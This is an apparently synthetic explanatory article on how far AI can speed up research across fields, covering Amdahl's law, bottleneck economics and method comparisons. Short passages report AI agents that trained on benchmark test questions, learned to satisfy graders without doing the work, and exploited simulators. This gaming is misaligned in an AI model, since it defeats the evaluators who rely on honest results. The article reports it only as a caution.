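# How Achievable AI Research Speedup Differs Across Scientific Fields

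## What a research speedup is and what sets the pace in different fields

A research speedup is how many times faster researchers do a given piece of research with artificial intelligence (AI) than without it. A speedup of 2 halves the time, and a speedup of 1 means no change. AI systems now write proofs and software, predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather and propose drugs, and estimates of the speedup vary widely. Blekhman collects several in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. Early users of Kosmos, a research system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, estimate that it does six months of research in a day, a speedup of roughly 180. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a speedup of about 10. These figures measure different things, since the first covers a set of desk tasks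 and the second covers a whole science.

### Task, project and field speedup

Suppose a plant scientist suspects that a soil fungus helps beans survive drought. The project lasts 40 weeks: 2 for reading and choosing a hypothesis, 4 for designing the experiment and getting seed and soil, 14 for growing and measuring a first crop, 4 for analysis, and 16 for a second crop in different soil to see whether the result holds.

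If an AI system does the two weeks of reading in under an hour, the *task speedup*, or speedup of that one step, is about 100. The *project speedup*, measured from the first idea to a tested result, is only 1.05, because the project shrinks from 40 weeks to 38.02. Blekhman calculates that if reading and hypothesis-making take 5% of a biomedical research project, doing them 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the time. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Even if AI and faster suppliers cut reading, design and analysis to nothing, growing the beans would still take 30 weeks, which limits the project speedup to 1.33. Growing is the *rate-limiting step*, the one that sets the pace because the others wait for it. Most of those weeks are also *fixed time*, which no amount of intelligence can shorten with present methods.

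*Field speedup* is how much faster a whole field progresses, measured by reliable results that other people use. It can exceed the project speedup, for instance when a new tool lets scientists attempt projects that nobody would have started before. It can also be lower than the project speedup if many of the extra results are wrong or go unread. Every speedup depends on the baseline, since the same system gives a much larger speedup over a researcher working by hand than over one who already has good software.

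### Throughput and turnaround time

A laboratory can also get more done without finishing any single experiment sooner. *Throughput* is the number of experiments or results completed per unit of time. *Turnaround time* is the time from starting one experiment to having its result. If the bean scientist rents a greenhouse with room for 200 pots instead of 10, throughput rises twentyfold but turnaround time stays at 14 weeks. The larger greenhouse helps a lot with comparing 200 fungi, but it helps little when each experiment depends on the result of the last, because five rounds in sequence still take 70 weeks.

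*Scaling Science* (2026) lists samples, instruments, and reaction and cultivation times as the constraints on physical laboratories. Money raises throughput by buying more samples and instruments, but it seldom makes a culture grow faster.

Some turnaround time is only waiting, though, and a laboratory can remove it. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that announced a laboratory able to go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six modules, drug design, is AI in the usual sense. The company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speedup came entirely from reorganising the laboratory, not from the AI. That slightly overstates the case, since a team that needs a month to choose its next molecule gains little from daily data.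 The 24 hours also cover only a first measurement in cells or mice, and much more testing is needed to show that a drug works in patients.

### The steps of a research project

Most research projects move through reading, hypothesis, design, experiment, analysis, validation and publication, usually returning to some earlier steps. AI agents, which are language-model systems that use tools such as databases and code to pursue a goal, have most changed the steps done at a desk. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, reports that agents sift through literature and query databases in minutes, where people took hours or days. Forming hypotheses has also sped up, with Co-Scientist, the company's agent for this step, returning a ranked list within about two days.

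Designing a study involves other people, because after choosing controls and sample sizes, a scientist has to ask for money and permission. Blekhman puts the wait for a successful grant application at 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and approvals for work on people or animals can add many months. An agent can draft the application, but a committee still has to meet to review it.

Fields differ most in how long their experiments take. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some disease studies produce no results until the animals have aged. Even purely computational experiments can take up most of a project's time. *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI agents the job of improving a small language model, with eight A100 chips (a data-centre processor) and 16 or 24 hours per task. In the runs with usable time records, waiting for training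 and grading took up 35 to 95% of the elapsed time. An agent that thought infinitely fast but ran the same training and grading would therefore have been at most 2.9 times as fast in the run with the least waiting, and at most 1.05 times as fast in the run with the most.

Analysis turns measurements into an answer. Much of it is code, and agents write serviceable code in minutes. Validation means finding out whether an idea, prediction or proof is right, and how long it takes depends on the field. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports the Google economist Mihai Codreanu's observation that a computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, while a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system to confirm its predicted function. An extreme example of computer checking is the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis,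 a famous conjecture about prime numbers, from November 2026. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program checks each logical step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took about 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

Publication time counts toward field speedup, because others have to learn of a result before they can build on it, but not toward project speedup, which is measured only up to the tested result. According to the London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS* (2025), papers at one of its journals took 265 days from submission to acceptance, down from 321 two years earlier.

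### What validation takes in nine fields

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect progress to be "highly jagged", with fields that can verify results by computer moving ahead of the others (*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, 2026). The table compares nine fields. Figures with a named source are published, and the other durations are rough estimates of usual practice.

| Field | What validation consists of | How long it takes | What it costs |
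|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker tests every step, or referees read the proof | 28 minutes for the longest of proofs in the check that Sutherland timed; 265 days to acceptance at a London Mathematical Society journal | Little computer time to check; far more to write the proof in checkable form |
| Software | Automatic tests run the program; users find the remaining faults | Seconds to hours for tests; months for rare faults | Computer time and engineers' reviews |
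| AI research | Researchers train or alter a model, then score it on unseen problems | 16 to 24 hours for a series of small experiments in the benchmark of Peng and colleagues; weeks or months for the largest models | Eight A100 chips in that benchmark; very large computing clusters at the frontier |
| Structural biology | Biologists measure a protein's shape with X-rays or an electron microscope | Weeks to years, since some proteins resist purification | Protein production and time on shared instruments |
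| Weather modelling | Forecasters compare predictions with observations | Hours against archived weather; ten days for a new ten-day forecast | Computer time, on top of an observing network that governments already fund |
| Drug development | Tests in cells and animals, then staged trials in people | Up to a decade or so, according to Tomašev and colleagues | About $2.6 billion per new drug, in a 2016 estimate that they cite |
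| Materials science | Chemists make the material and measure its properties | Days to months; longer for wear and ageing | Ingredients, some of them scarce, and instrument time |
| Astronomy | Astronomers look for the predicted signal with a sensitive enough instrument | Days if archives hold the data; years if someone must build the instrument | Rationed telescope time, or a new facility |
| Ecology | Field teams repeat measurements across sites and years | One or more growing seasons; decades for forests | Field crews, land and return visits |

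The fast check in the mathematics row is possible only once someone has written the proof in Lean. *AIProver* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude needed eleven days and six billion output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes) to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had accepted since the 1990s. In a smaller case, described in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), one mathematician supervising several AI tools went from an open conjecture in plasma physics to a checked proof within days, at a cost of only $200.

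Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement has the intended meaning. *EconCSLib* (2026), a library of economics and computing papers that AI has helped to translate, held nearly a million lines of Lean by July 2026. It describes the human part of the process, confirming that the translated statements match the papers, as the laborious part. For the Riemann Hypothesis, experts had vetted the formal statement beforehand, which helped the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certify the proof about a day after its release. Three days after the release, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) pointed out that nobody could yet explain the argument from end to end. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem at once, but they will have to wait longer to reuse the proof's methods, and a good deal of the field speedup depends on those methods.

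Slow fields have tried to move their tests onto computers. Tomašev and colleagues describe two ways to do this, both with limits. Existing records, such as hospital data, show correlations but generally cannot establish causes. Simulations let scientists intervene at will, but they are approximations, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well in a simulator and fail outside it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to decide which ideas deserve a real experiment.

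A field's place in the table also changes over time. The price of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, while the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years.

### Why cheap automatic validation helps twice

A mathematician or programmer with an automatic checker learns within minutes whether an attempt worked, and tries again. The same checker can also train the AI through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, the checker grades them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes formal mathematics as a natural setting for this, with the Lean compiler as "an incorruptible referee". Google DeepMind similarly says that agents are strong at coding because training data are plentiful and a computer can usually check the answer.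 A greenhouse experiment that takes 14 weeks to test one attempt is too slow to provide thousands of grades. Fields where tests were already fast therefore also tend to get the more capable AI.

An archive of past results can partly make up for slow tests. Weather services hold decades of observations, and structural biologists have deposited solved protein structures in a public databank since the 1970s. Researchers in both fields can train models on these records, but they still have to wait for new measurements to test new claims.

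A model graded automatically may learn to satisfy the grader without doing the work. Agents in an earlier benchmark had trained on the test questions, so Peng and colleagues withheld their test data from the agents, ran the grader separately and cut the agents' network access.

### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

*Conjecture Machines*, an essay from Google DeepMind, takes its title from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by conjecture and refutation. It argues that agents have made conjectures abundant and fairly cheap, while refutations remain slow and costly because they depend on laboratories and institutions. The essay divides the work into having ideas, searching for the best candidate, and validation. Its example of search is AlphaEvolve, an agent that generates many candidate algorithms, scores them, and builds new ones from the best. A high score may be enough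 to validate an algorithm, but a chemist still has to make and measure a top-scoring catalyst. Mathematics and computer science are the main exceptions to the argument, though the company's own researchers worry that even there AI will produce proofs faster than people can absorb them. Automated laboratories help in some fields, but they are expensive and don't make cells grow faster.

The essay contains interviews and a few cases, but no counts of ideas or tests. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) finds that scientists report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, but that study also comes largely from Google, and Tomašev was among the essay's interviewees. Blekhman's view therefore matters, because he is a critic of the AI companies' forecasts and still reaches much the same diagnosis, though he puts more of the blame on institutions. Grant decisions and peer review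 are slow by custom, and funders and journals could shorten them without new technology, so it would be a mistake to count them as fixed time.

The argument still allows a large speedup if AI can pick better ideas to test. Suppose one idea in twenty works and the bean scientist tests them one at a time, so success takes twenty crops on average. If AI ranks the ideas well enough that one in five works, success takes five crops on average, and that part of the project goes four times faster even though the beans grow at the same rate. Tomašev and colleagues hope for something like this in medicine, where models that reject failing candidates early would lower the average cost of a successful drug. Some early evidence is less encouraging. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a comparison in which AI-generated ideas lost more of their apparent quality than human ones once researchers carried them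 out. In an experiment in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), twelve leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses, so a long list of AI-generated ideas may contain few distinct ones to test.

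## Theory: how the slowest step limits a field

Amdahl's law, which limited the speedup of the bean project, takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a project takes one unit of time without AI, and a fraction *f* of that time goes on work that AI can speed up. If AI does this work *S* times faster, it takes *f*/*S*, while the rest of the project still takes 1 − *f*. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

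speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

As S grows, f/S shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − f). In the bean project, f was 10/40, so the ceiling was 1.33.

The law depends on three strong assumptions: the steps happen one after another, AI does not change how long the other steps take, and the project still needs all the same steps.

### From one project to a whole field

Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law to entire fields. He sorts the causes of slow progress into insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification (which includes regulation). AI mainly speeds up the first two. He estimates that AI can address perhaps 90% of the work in pure mathematics, which limits the speedup to 10 times. His estimate is perhaps 30% for commercial aviation, where companies have to build prototypes, run thousands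 of hours of physical tests, convince regulators and replace whole fleets. That limits the speedup to about 1.4 times.

These shares are guesses, which Duraisamy presents as a way of thinking about the problem. A wrong guess changes the ceiling far more in mathematics than in aviation. If the true share in mathematics is 85%, the ceiling is 6.7, but if it is 95%, the ceiling is 20. In aviation, an error of five points either way only moves the ceiling between 1.3 and 1.5. Where AI can do nearly everything, the speedup depends on the small share of work it can't do, which nobody has measured well.

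A field may also stay well below its ceiling. With f at 90%, AI that works 10 times faster gives a speedup of 5.3, and AI that works 100 times faster gives 9.2. Duraisamy adds that his categories overlap and that the shares could change as AI improves, for example if it helps build tools that remove a physical obstacle.

### A three-year biomedical project

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed calculation, in which a project's length is its compressible time divided by the speedup, plus its fixed time. The paper's hypothetical project lasts 36 months, about as long as a PhD project. Cognitive work, such as reading, design, analysis and writing, takes 24 months. Physical laboratory work takes the other 12, of which 3 are fixed because cells or animals need that long to grow.

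They then consider two levels of AI. Current systems, once in wide use, make both kinds of work 2 times faster. Hypothetical future systems make cognitive work 100 times faster and physical work 25 times faster. With the future systems, the cognitive work takes 24/100 = 0.24 months and the compressible laboratory work takes 9/25 = 0.36 months. Adding the 3 fixed months gives 3.6 months, a speedup of 10. The table shows every combination.

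| | Physical work at present speed | Physical work 2x faster | Physical work 25x faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive work at present speed** | 36 months (1x) | 31.5 months (1.1x) | 27.4 months (1.3x) |
| **Cognitive work 2x faster** | 24 months (1.5x) | 19.5 months (1.8x) | 15.4 months (2.3x) |
| **Cognitive work 100x faster** | 12.2 months (3x) | 7.7 months (4.7x) | 3.6 months (10x) |

Making only the cognitive work a hundred times faster speeds up the whole project about threefold, because the 12 months of laboratory work remain. Using only robots helps even less, because two thirds of the project is desk work.

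The tenfold result depends heavily on the 3 fixed months. If the project still had 12 months of physical work but none of it were fixed, the future systems would give a speedup of 50. One fixed month reduces that to 21, six months to 5.6, and all twelve to 2.9. With current systems, fixing all twelve months only lowers the speedup from 2 to 1.5. The faster AI makes the other work, the more fixed time limits the overall speedup. Three months is also a small allowance for much of medicine. One researcher whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted pointed to studies that look for an effect three months after an intervention, a wait that would use up the whole allowance.

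Their classification of tasks also inflates the speedup. They divide research into nine tasks and count all but running the experiment as cognitive, including ethics approval and publication, so the hundredfold speedup applies to committees and journals too. Yet they cite average ethics approval times of 50 to 138 days, and a study in which peer review took 17 weeks although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round. If 6 of the 24 cognitive months are such waits and do not shorten, the project takes 9.5 months and the speedup falls from 10 to 3.8. Institutions could shorten these waits, as Blekhman argues, but a better model alone does not.

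### Where the factors of 2, 25 and 100 come from

The team took the factors from a review of work published up to March 2025, which yielded 20 speedups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3 or very large (above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones). The factor of 2 represents the lower group, and the factors of 25 and 100 are cautious choices from the upper group.

Nearly all of the large figures are task speedups. One system wrote a Wikipedia-style article in 8 minutes, while human editors reported taking 10 to 40 hours. Another found differences in gene activity between samples in 5 minutes, while two bioinformatics facilities quote 10 to 12 hours for such a job. The human times in both comparisons came from separate sources, so people and machines were not tested on the same work under the same conditions. Applying a 100-fold speedup to all 24 months of cognitive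 work assumes that every other desk task, including working out why an experiment failed, will speed up as much as the best published examples.

Some of the speedup figures for physical work measure throughput. An automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in 8 days. Each would have taken about half a day by hand, so the system's throughput was about 40 times higher. It handled 16 samples at once and worked around the clock, so a chemist who needs each result before choosing the next experiment gains much less. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge the difference between speed and throughput, but their formula treats the factor of 25 as a reduction in time.

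They also asked eight biomedical researchers, each of whom had led a project published in a leading journal, to judge the projected speedups against that project. These projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the hypothetical project, with a similar share of cognitive work (73%). All seven who rated experiment design thought a hundredfold speedup was too high, as did seven of eight for generating hypotheses. Seven of eight also thought a 25-fold speedup was too high for running experiments. The researchers were more open to large speedups in paperwork. Four of seven found the projected speedup plausible for ethics approval, four of eight for writing the paper, and three of eight for publication.

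Eight people are too few to be conclusive, but they had seen a summary of the published speedups before answering, which if anything should have raised their answers. Their doubts about running experiments affect the result most. The project speedup is still 6.3 if all cognitive work speeds up 10 times instead of 100, but 4.7 if physical work speeds up only 2 times instead of 25. All eight also rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools, which the formula doesn't include, as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

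### Changing the number of experiments

Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately leave out two possibilities: that simulations replace some experiments, and that AI chooses experiments so well that a project needs fewer. Either could change the answer a great deal, because many projects are searches. Researchers choose an experiment, run it, study the result and repeat until something works. For a search,

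project time = number of cycles × length of a cycle

and the speedup is the reduction in the number of cycles multiplied by the reduction in their length. Fixed time limits only how short each cycle can be.

The bean scientist's search took 20 crops on average when one fungus in twenty worked, and 5 once AI had ranked the candidates. Suppose each crop takes 14 weeks to grow, and choosing a fungus and analysing the result takes another 2. Without AI, the search takes 320 weeks. Making the choosing and analysis instantaneous cuts this to 280 weeks, a speedup of 1.14. Ranking the candidates as well cuts it to 70 weeks, an overall speedup of 4.6.

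Parallel runs also reduce the number of cycles, with or without AI. If she tests ten fungi in each crop, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, so she needs 2.5 crops on average instead of 20. Adding the AI's ranking raises the chance to 89% and cuts the average to 1.1 crops. The ranking makes this search only 2.2 times faster, compared with four times when she tests one fungus per crop, because no search can take less than one crop. A laboratory with plenty of greenhouse space would mostly save pots rather than time. The ranking saves more time where researchers can run only a few tests at once, or where each test depends on the last.

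A simulation can help even if it is often wrong. If 50 out of 1,000 fungi are good, a simulation that correctly classifies 80% of both good and bad fungi passes 40 good ones and 190 bad ones. About one in six of those that pass will work, up from one in twenty, so a search that tests one fungus at a time becomes about 3.5 times faster. The simulation also rejects 10 good fungi, or one in five, which matters little with 1,000 candidates but a lot with 20. The calculation assumes that the errors are random, which fails if an AI exploits the simulator's mistakes, as Tomašev and colleagues warn.

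Simulation can fully replace physical tests only when the thing being tested is digital. An AI system can go through every stage of software development thousands of times without touching the physical world, but new drugs and computer chips need physical tests (Oettl, 2026, *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*).

### Stages of discovery that multiply

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) turn this kind of search into a model of scientific productivity. (Their paper is also called *AI in Science*, but it is a different work from the study by Codreanu and colleagues.) They divide discovery into four stages and illustrate them with the search for a drug. A team first finds a question, such as why no known drug binds to a faulty protein. It then needs an idea, such as a family of small molecules that might bind. Next it designs a particular molecule, and finally it tests that molecule. Output per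 scientist is the product of four terms:

output per scientist = α × βA × γ × δ

Here α is the chance that the team finds a question in a given period. βA is the chance that it finds a usable idea, and this chance rises with the stock of existing ideas, A. The chance that a tested design works is γ, so the team needs 1/γ tests on average to find one that works. The last term, δ, is the number of tests a scientist can do per period. In the bean example, better ranking raised γ from 1/20 to 1/5.

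Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles output, whatever the others are. But the first three terms are probabilities and cannot exceed 1, so the gain from improving each is capped, as in Amdahl's law. If one design in twenty works today, perfect design can raise output at most 20-fold. Only δ can keep rising, and in many fields it depends on equipment and living material.

The formula also measures output per scientist, which indicates little about how soon a project ends. Agrawal and colleagues assume that a team always has enough scientists to run all the tests it needs, so an increase in γ or δ raises productivity by letting a smaller team do the same work. A laboratory could double its output per scientist this way without finishing any project sooner.

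They expect AI to speed up some fields more than others. AI helps most with design in fields that have large datasets, such as biology. Making and measuring new compounds still slows materials science, and clinical testing may slow medicine. They see less scope for AI in theoretical physics, because progress there depends more on new concepts than on patterns in data. In machine learning, researchers can run thousands of experiments a day.

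The argument depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that a test gives a clear yes or no. If results are ambiguous, as they often are in biology, a team has to repeat tests and gains less from good designs. The second is that human judgment remains necessary at every stage for roughly the next ten years. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that AI may eventually acquire this judgment, and if it does, the number of scientists will no longer be a useful measure of research input.

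### How easily reasoning can replace experiments

Amdahl's law and the four-stage model differ in how far they allow a gain in one part of research to make up for slowness in another. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If reasoning becomes cheap, σ is high if laboratories respond by doing much more reasoning and fewer experiments, and low if they still need almost as many experiments as before.

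The usual formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. With reasoning C, experiments E and equal weights, research output R is

R = (½C^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Let C and E both start at 1, so R is also 1. AI then multiplies the amount of reasoning while the number of experiments stays the same. The table gives the resulting output.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the reasoning | 100 times the reasoning | Unlimited reasoning |
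|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes a harmonic mean, which is Amdahl's law with half the work open to AI. Speeding up that half tenfold raises output by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. When σ is 1, the inputs multiply, as in the four-stage model. Output always has a ceiling when σ is below 1, but at 0.9 the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters in practice. Knowing that a field has bottlenecks is therefore not enough to estimate its speedup. Even among fields with bottlenecks, a hundredfold increase in reasoning raises output by a third when σ is 0.3 and more than sevenfold when σ is 0.9.

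The value of σ is hard to estimate and remains in dispute even for AI research, where the two main inputs are researchers and computing power. The assumption that σ is constant is also doubtful. The bean scientist can replace 15 of her 20 crops with better reasoning, but she can never replace the last one. No single value of σ describes her work, because substitution is easy at first and later becomes impossible.

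### AI within a research budget

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies a CES function to all the tasks in a research field. How much AI raises the rate of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. In his main examples, σ is 0.5, and machines and other non-labour inputs account for a third of the research budget, roughly the share in American and OECD statistics.

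If machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law would give only 1.5 for a project that spent a third of its time on such tasks. The first figure is higher because, once the machines' tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can shift their third of the budget to people. This raises spending on the remaining tasks by half, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. That reasoning suits a laboratory short of staff better than one waiting for mice to age, because extra money does not shorten the wait.

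Much of the non-labour budget also goes on telescopes, centrifuges, buildings and materials, which AI does not replace. If AI performs only half of the non-labour tasks, progress becomes just 1.44 times as fast, even if AI is infinitely productive at those tasks.

If infinitely productive machines took over a quarter of the research tasks that people do now, progress would be 4 times as fast. If they took over 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. However capable the machines are, a tenfold speedup requires them to take over about half of the human tasks. Benjamin Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. He expects very large gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is cognitive, but possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

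These are initial speedups for a given budget at given prices. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, the gain shrinks as the field advances. New instruments can also create new tasks for humans, which holds down the share of tasks that machines perform.

The evidence for a σ of 0.5 is limited. Benjamin Jones draws on an earlier study he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found bottlenecks (a σ below 1) in all of them, with a median σ of about 0.5. But that study compared projects staffed by different people. How well a strong researcher can make up for a weak one may be little evidence of how well AI reasoning can make up for a missing experiment.

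He also argues from history that a computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly points out that computers invert matrices at great speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This is good evidence that speeding up one narrow task does little for a field, but it is weaker evidence about AI because AI systems have begun to choose hypotheses.

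### Weak links

The economists' argument goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017). It starts from William Baumol's "cost disease", the tendency of activities that improve slowly to take up a growing share of spending, and concludes that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such activities weak links and estimates their effect on the whole American economy.

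They set σ at 0.3. If AI performs a set of tasks that accounts for a share *s* of the economy, and does so with infinite productivity, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the economy, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, an estimated third of the economy, would raise output by a little under a fifth. At a σ of 0.5, the gain from cognitive work would be 50%, and at 0.75 output would more than triple.

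That calculation holds the other tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti also build a model in which machines help produce ideas, the ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If machines improve at the rate typical of American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its present trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need human labour.

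The result would therefore fail if σ were 1 or more, or if every essential task were automated. Both are hard to rule out. The σ value of 0.3 comes from studies of how capital replaces labour across the economy, which is quite different from how reasoning replaces experiments in a laboratory. The history of automation comes from asking ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines performed in each period. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the estimated lead of machines over people in yearly improvement would fall from at least 3.6 percentage points to at least 0.1.

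*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to these weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) criticizes the model and forecasts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that automation will arrive earlier than the economists expect.

The date of full automation matters less for a single scientific field than for the economy. The weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model are tasks that people perform, and a sufficiently capable machine removes them. But a laboratory with no human staff would still have to wait 14 weeks for a crop of beans. Removing that wait would require a different kind of test, such as a trustworthy simulation or an early sign in the seedling that predicts the final yield.

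## Controlled comparisons: AI against other methods and researchers with and without AI

Theory shows how a slow step limits a project, but researchers need controlled comparisons to measure how much faster AI makes the other steps and how often its answers are good enough to use. They either run an AI method and an older method on the same problem, or have people do the same kind of work with and without AI.

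### AI against older methods of analysis

In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) collected 2,507 comparisons between methods of scientific analysis from 268 papers published between 2000 and early 2025 in 27 disciplines. To be included, a paper had to compare at least two methods on the same task and report how well each performed and how much computing it needed.

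The methods fall into three families. Traditional statistics finds patterns in data without neural networks, and here it includes techniques such as random forests that many people would call machine learning. Scientific computing, or simulation, calculates answers from known laws, for example by solving the equations of airflow. AI here means neural networks. A network that replaces a simulation is a *surrogate model*, which is a model trained to imitate a simulation or measurement using far fewer resources.

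A neural network replaced an older method in 1,122 of the comparisons (statistics in 825, simulation in 297). Most of the others were between two methods from the same family. The papers use hundreds of different measures of performance and cost, so Manso and colleagues first recorded only whether AI did better or worse and whether it cost more or less. They counted a tie in performance as better if AI cost less and as worse if it cost more.

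| What AI replaced | Better and cheaper | Better but costlier | Worse but cheaper | Worse and costlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional statistics (825 comparisons) | 13.9% | 59.6% | 2.8% | 23.6% |
| Simulation (297 comparisons) | 41.1% | 6.7% | 44.8% | 7.4% |
| Both (1,122 comparisons) | 21.1% | 45.6% | 13.9% | 19.3% |

Compared with statistical methods, AI usually made better predictions but used more computing. In nearly a quarter of cases, it used more computing and did no better. One neural network that predicted the heat from spent nuclear fuel took 32 times as long to train as the statistical method and made larger errors. Compared with simulations, AI used less computing in 86% of cases but did worse slightly more often than it did better. For example, a network that estimated the properties of gravitational-wave sources ran about 10,000 times faster than the standard method,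 but its average error was 22%, compared with 18% for the standard method.

Some papers also gave numbers for computing use. For these, Manso and colleagues averaged the base-10 logarithm of the AI method's computing use divided by the older method's. The average was 0.996 against statistics, meaning AI used about 10 times as much computing, and −2.788 against simulation, meaning AI reduced computing use by a factor of about 614. A few very large savings raise the average saving against simulation, and the median saving was about 330-fold. The simulation figures come from 137 comparisons, which measured computing use as running time, total elapsed time or use of hardware.

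### What cheaper computing does for a project

A 614-fold saving applies to one step, so it is at most a task speedup. If simulation takes up a fifth of a project's time, Amdahl's law gives a project speedup of 1.25, and an instantaneous simulation would give practically the same. The tenfold slowdown from replacing statistics may matter just as little. An analysis that takes ten minutes instead of one hardly delays a project that took two years to gather its data, and a more accurate result may well justify the extra time.

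Surrogate models also take computation to set up, because someone usually has to run the original simulation many times to produce training examples. Suppose that takes 1,000 runs, and that each run of the surrogate then uses 1/614 as much computation as a run of the original. A researcher who needs only 1,000 results saves nothing. One who needs 10,000 uses about a tenth of the computation the original simulation would take, and one who needs a million uses about 1/380. The savings are therefore largest for work that repeats the same kind of calculation for years, such as weather forecasting.

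### Differences between fields

Manso and colleagues grouped the 27 disciplines into seven clusters. The table shows what happened in each when AI replaced an older method.

| Field | Comparisons | Better and cheaper | Better but costlier | Worse but cheaper | Worse and costlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and space sciences | 193 | 38.3% | 31.1% | 21.8% | 8.8% |
| Environmental and agricultural sciences | 33 | 27.3% | 63.6% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
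| Economics and finance | 134 | 24.6% | 53.0% | 0.7% | 21.6% |
| Physics, chemistry, materials and related fields | 369 | 21.7% | 30.9% | 25.7% | 21.7% |
| Engineering | 59 | 15.3% | 37.3% | 8.5% | 39.0% |
| Mixed subjects | 83 | 14.5% | 74.7% | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| Life sciences | 251 | 8.0% | 64.5% | 4.0% | 23.5% |

AI did better than the older method in 73% of the life-science comparisons, slightly more than the 69% in Earth and space sciences, so the 8.0% for life sciences does not mean that AI works badly in biology and medicine. The two fields differ much more on cost. AI was cheaper in 60% of the Earth and space comparisons but only 12% of the life-science ones, where it mostly replaced statistical methods that were already cheap.

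To separate the effect of the field from the effect of the method AI replaced, Manso and colleagues calculated the share of better-and-cheaper results each field would have if AI performed equally well against each older method in every field. About 55% of the Earth and space comparisons were against statistics and 45% against simulation, so the expected share is 0.55 × 13.9% + 0.45 × 41.1%, or about 26%. The actual share was 38.3%. Physics, chemistry and materials science had almost the same mix of older methods and so the same expected share, but their actual share was only 21.7%, so the mix can't explain the gap between the two groups.

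Something else about the fields must therefore matter. Manso and colleagues suggest that neural networks may suit quantities that vary over space and time in regular, physical ways, such as temperature and air pressure. That is plausible, but other explanations are possible. "Simulation" covers both climate models and quantum calculations of molecules, and one may be much easier to imitate than the other. The gap is also less certain than the statistical test implies, because the test treats every comparison as independent even though each paper contributed more than nine on average.

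Even when AI replaced only statistics, it was better and cheaper less often in the life sciences (6.2% of cases) than across all fields (13.9%).

### Publication bias and the 2025 cutoff

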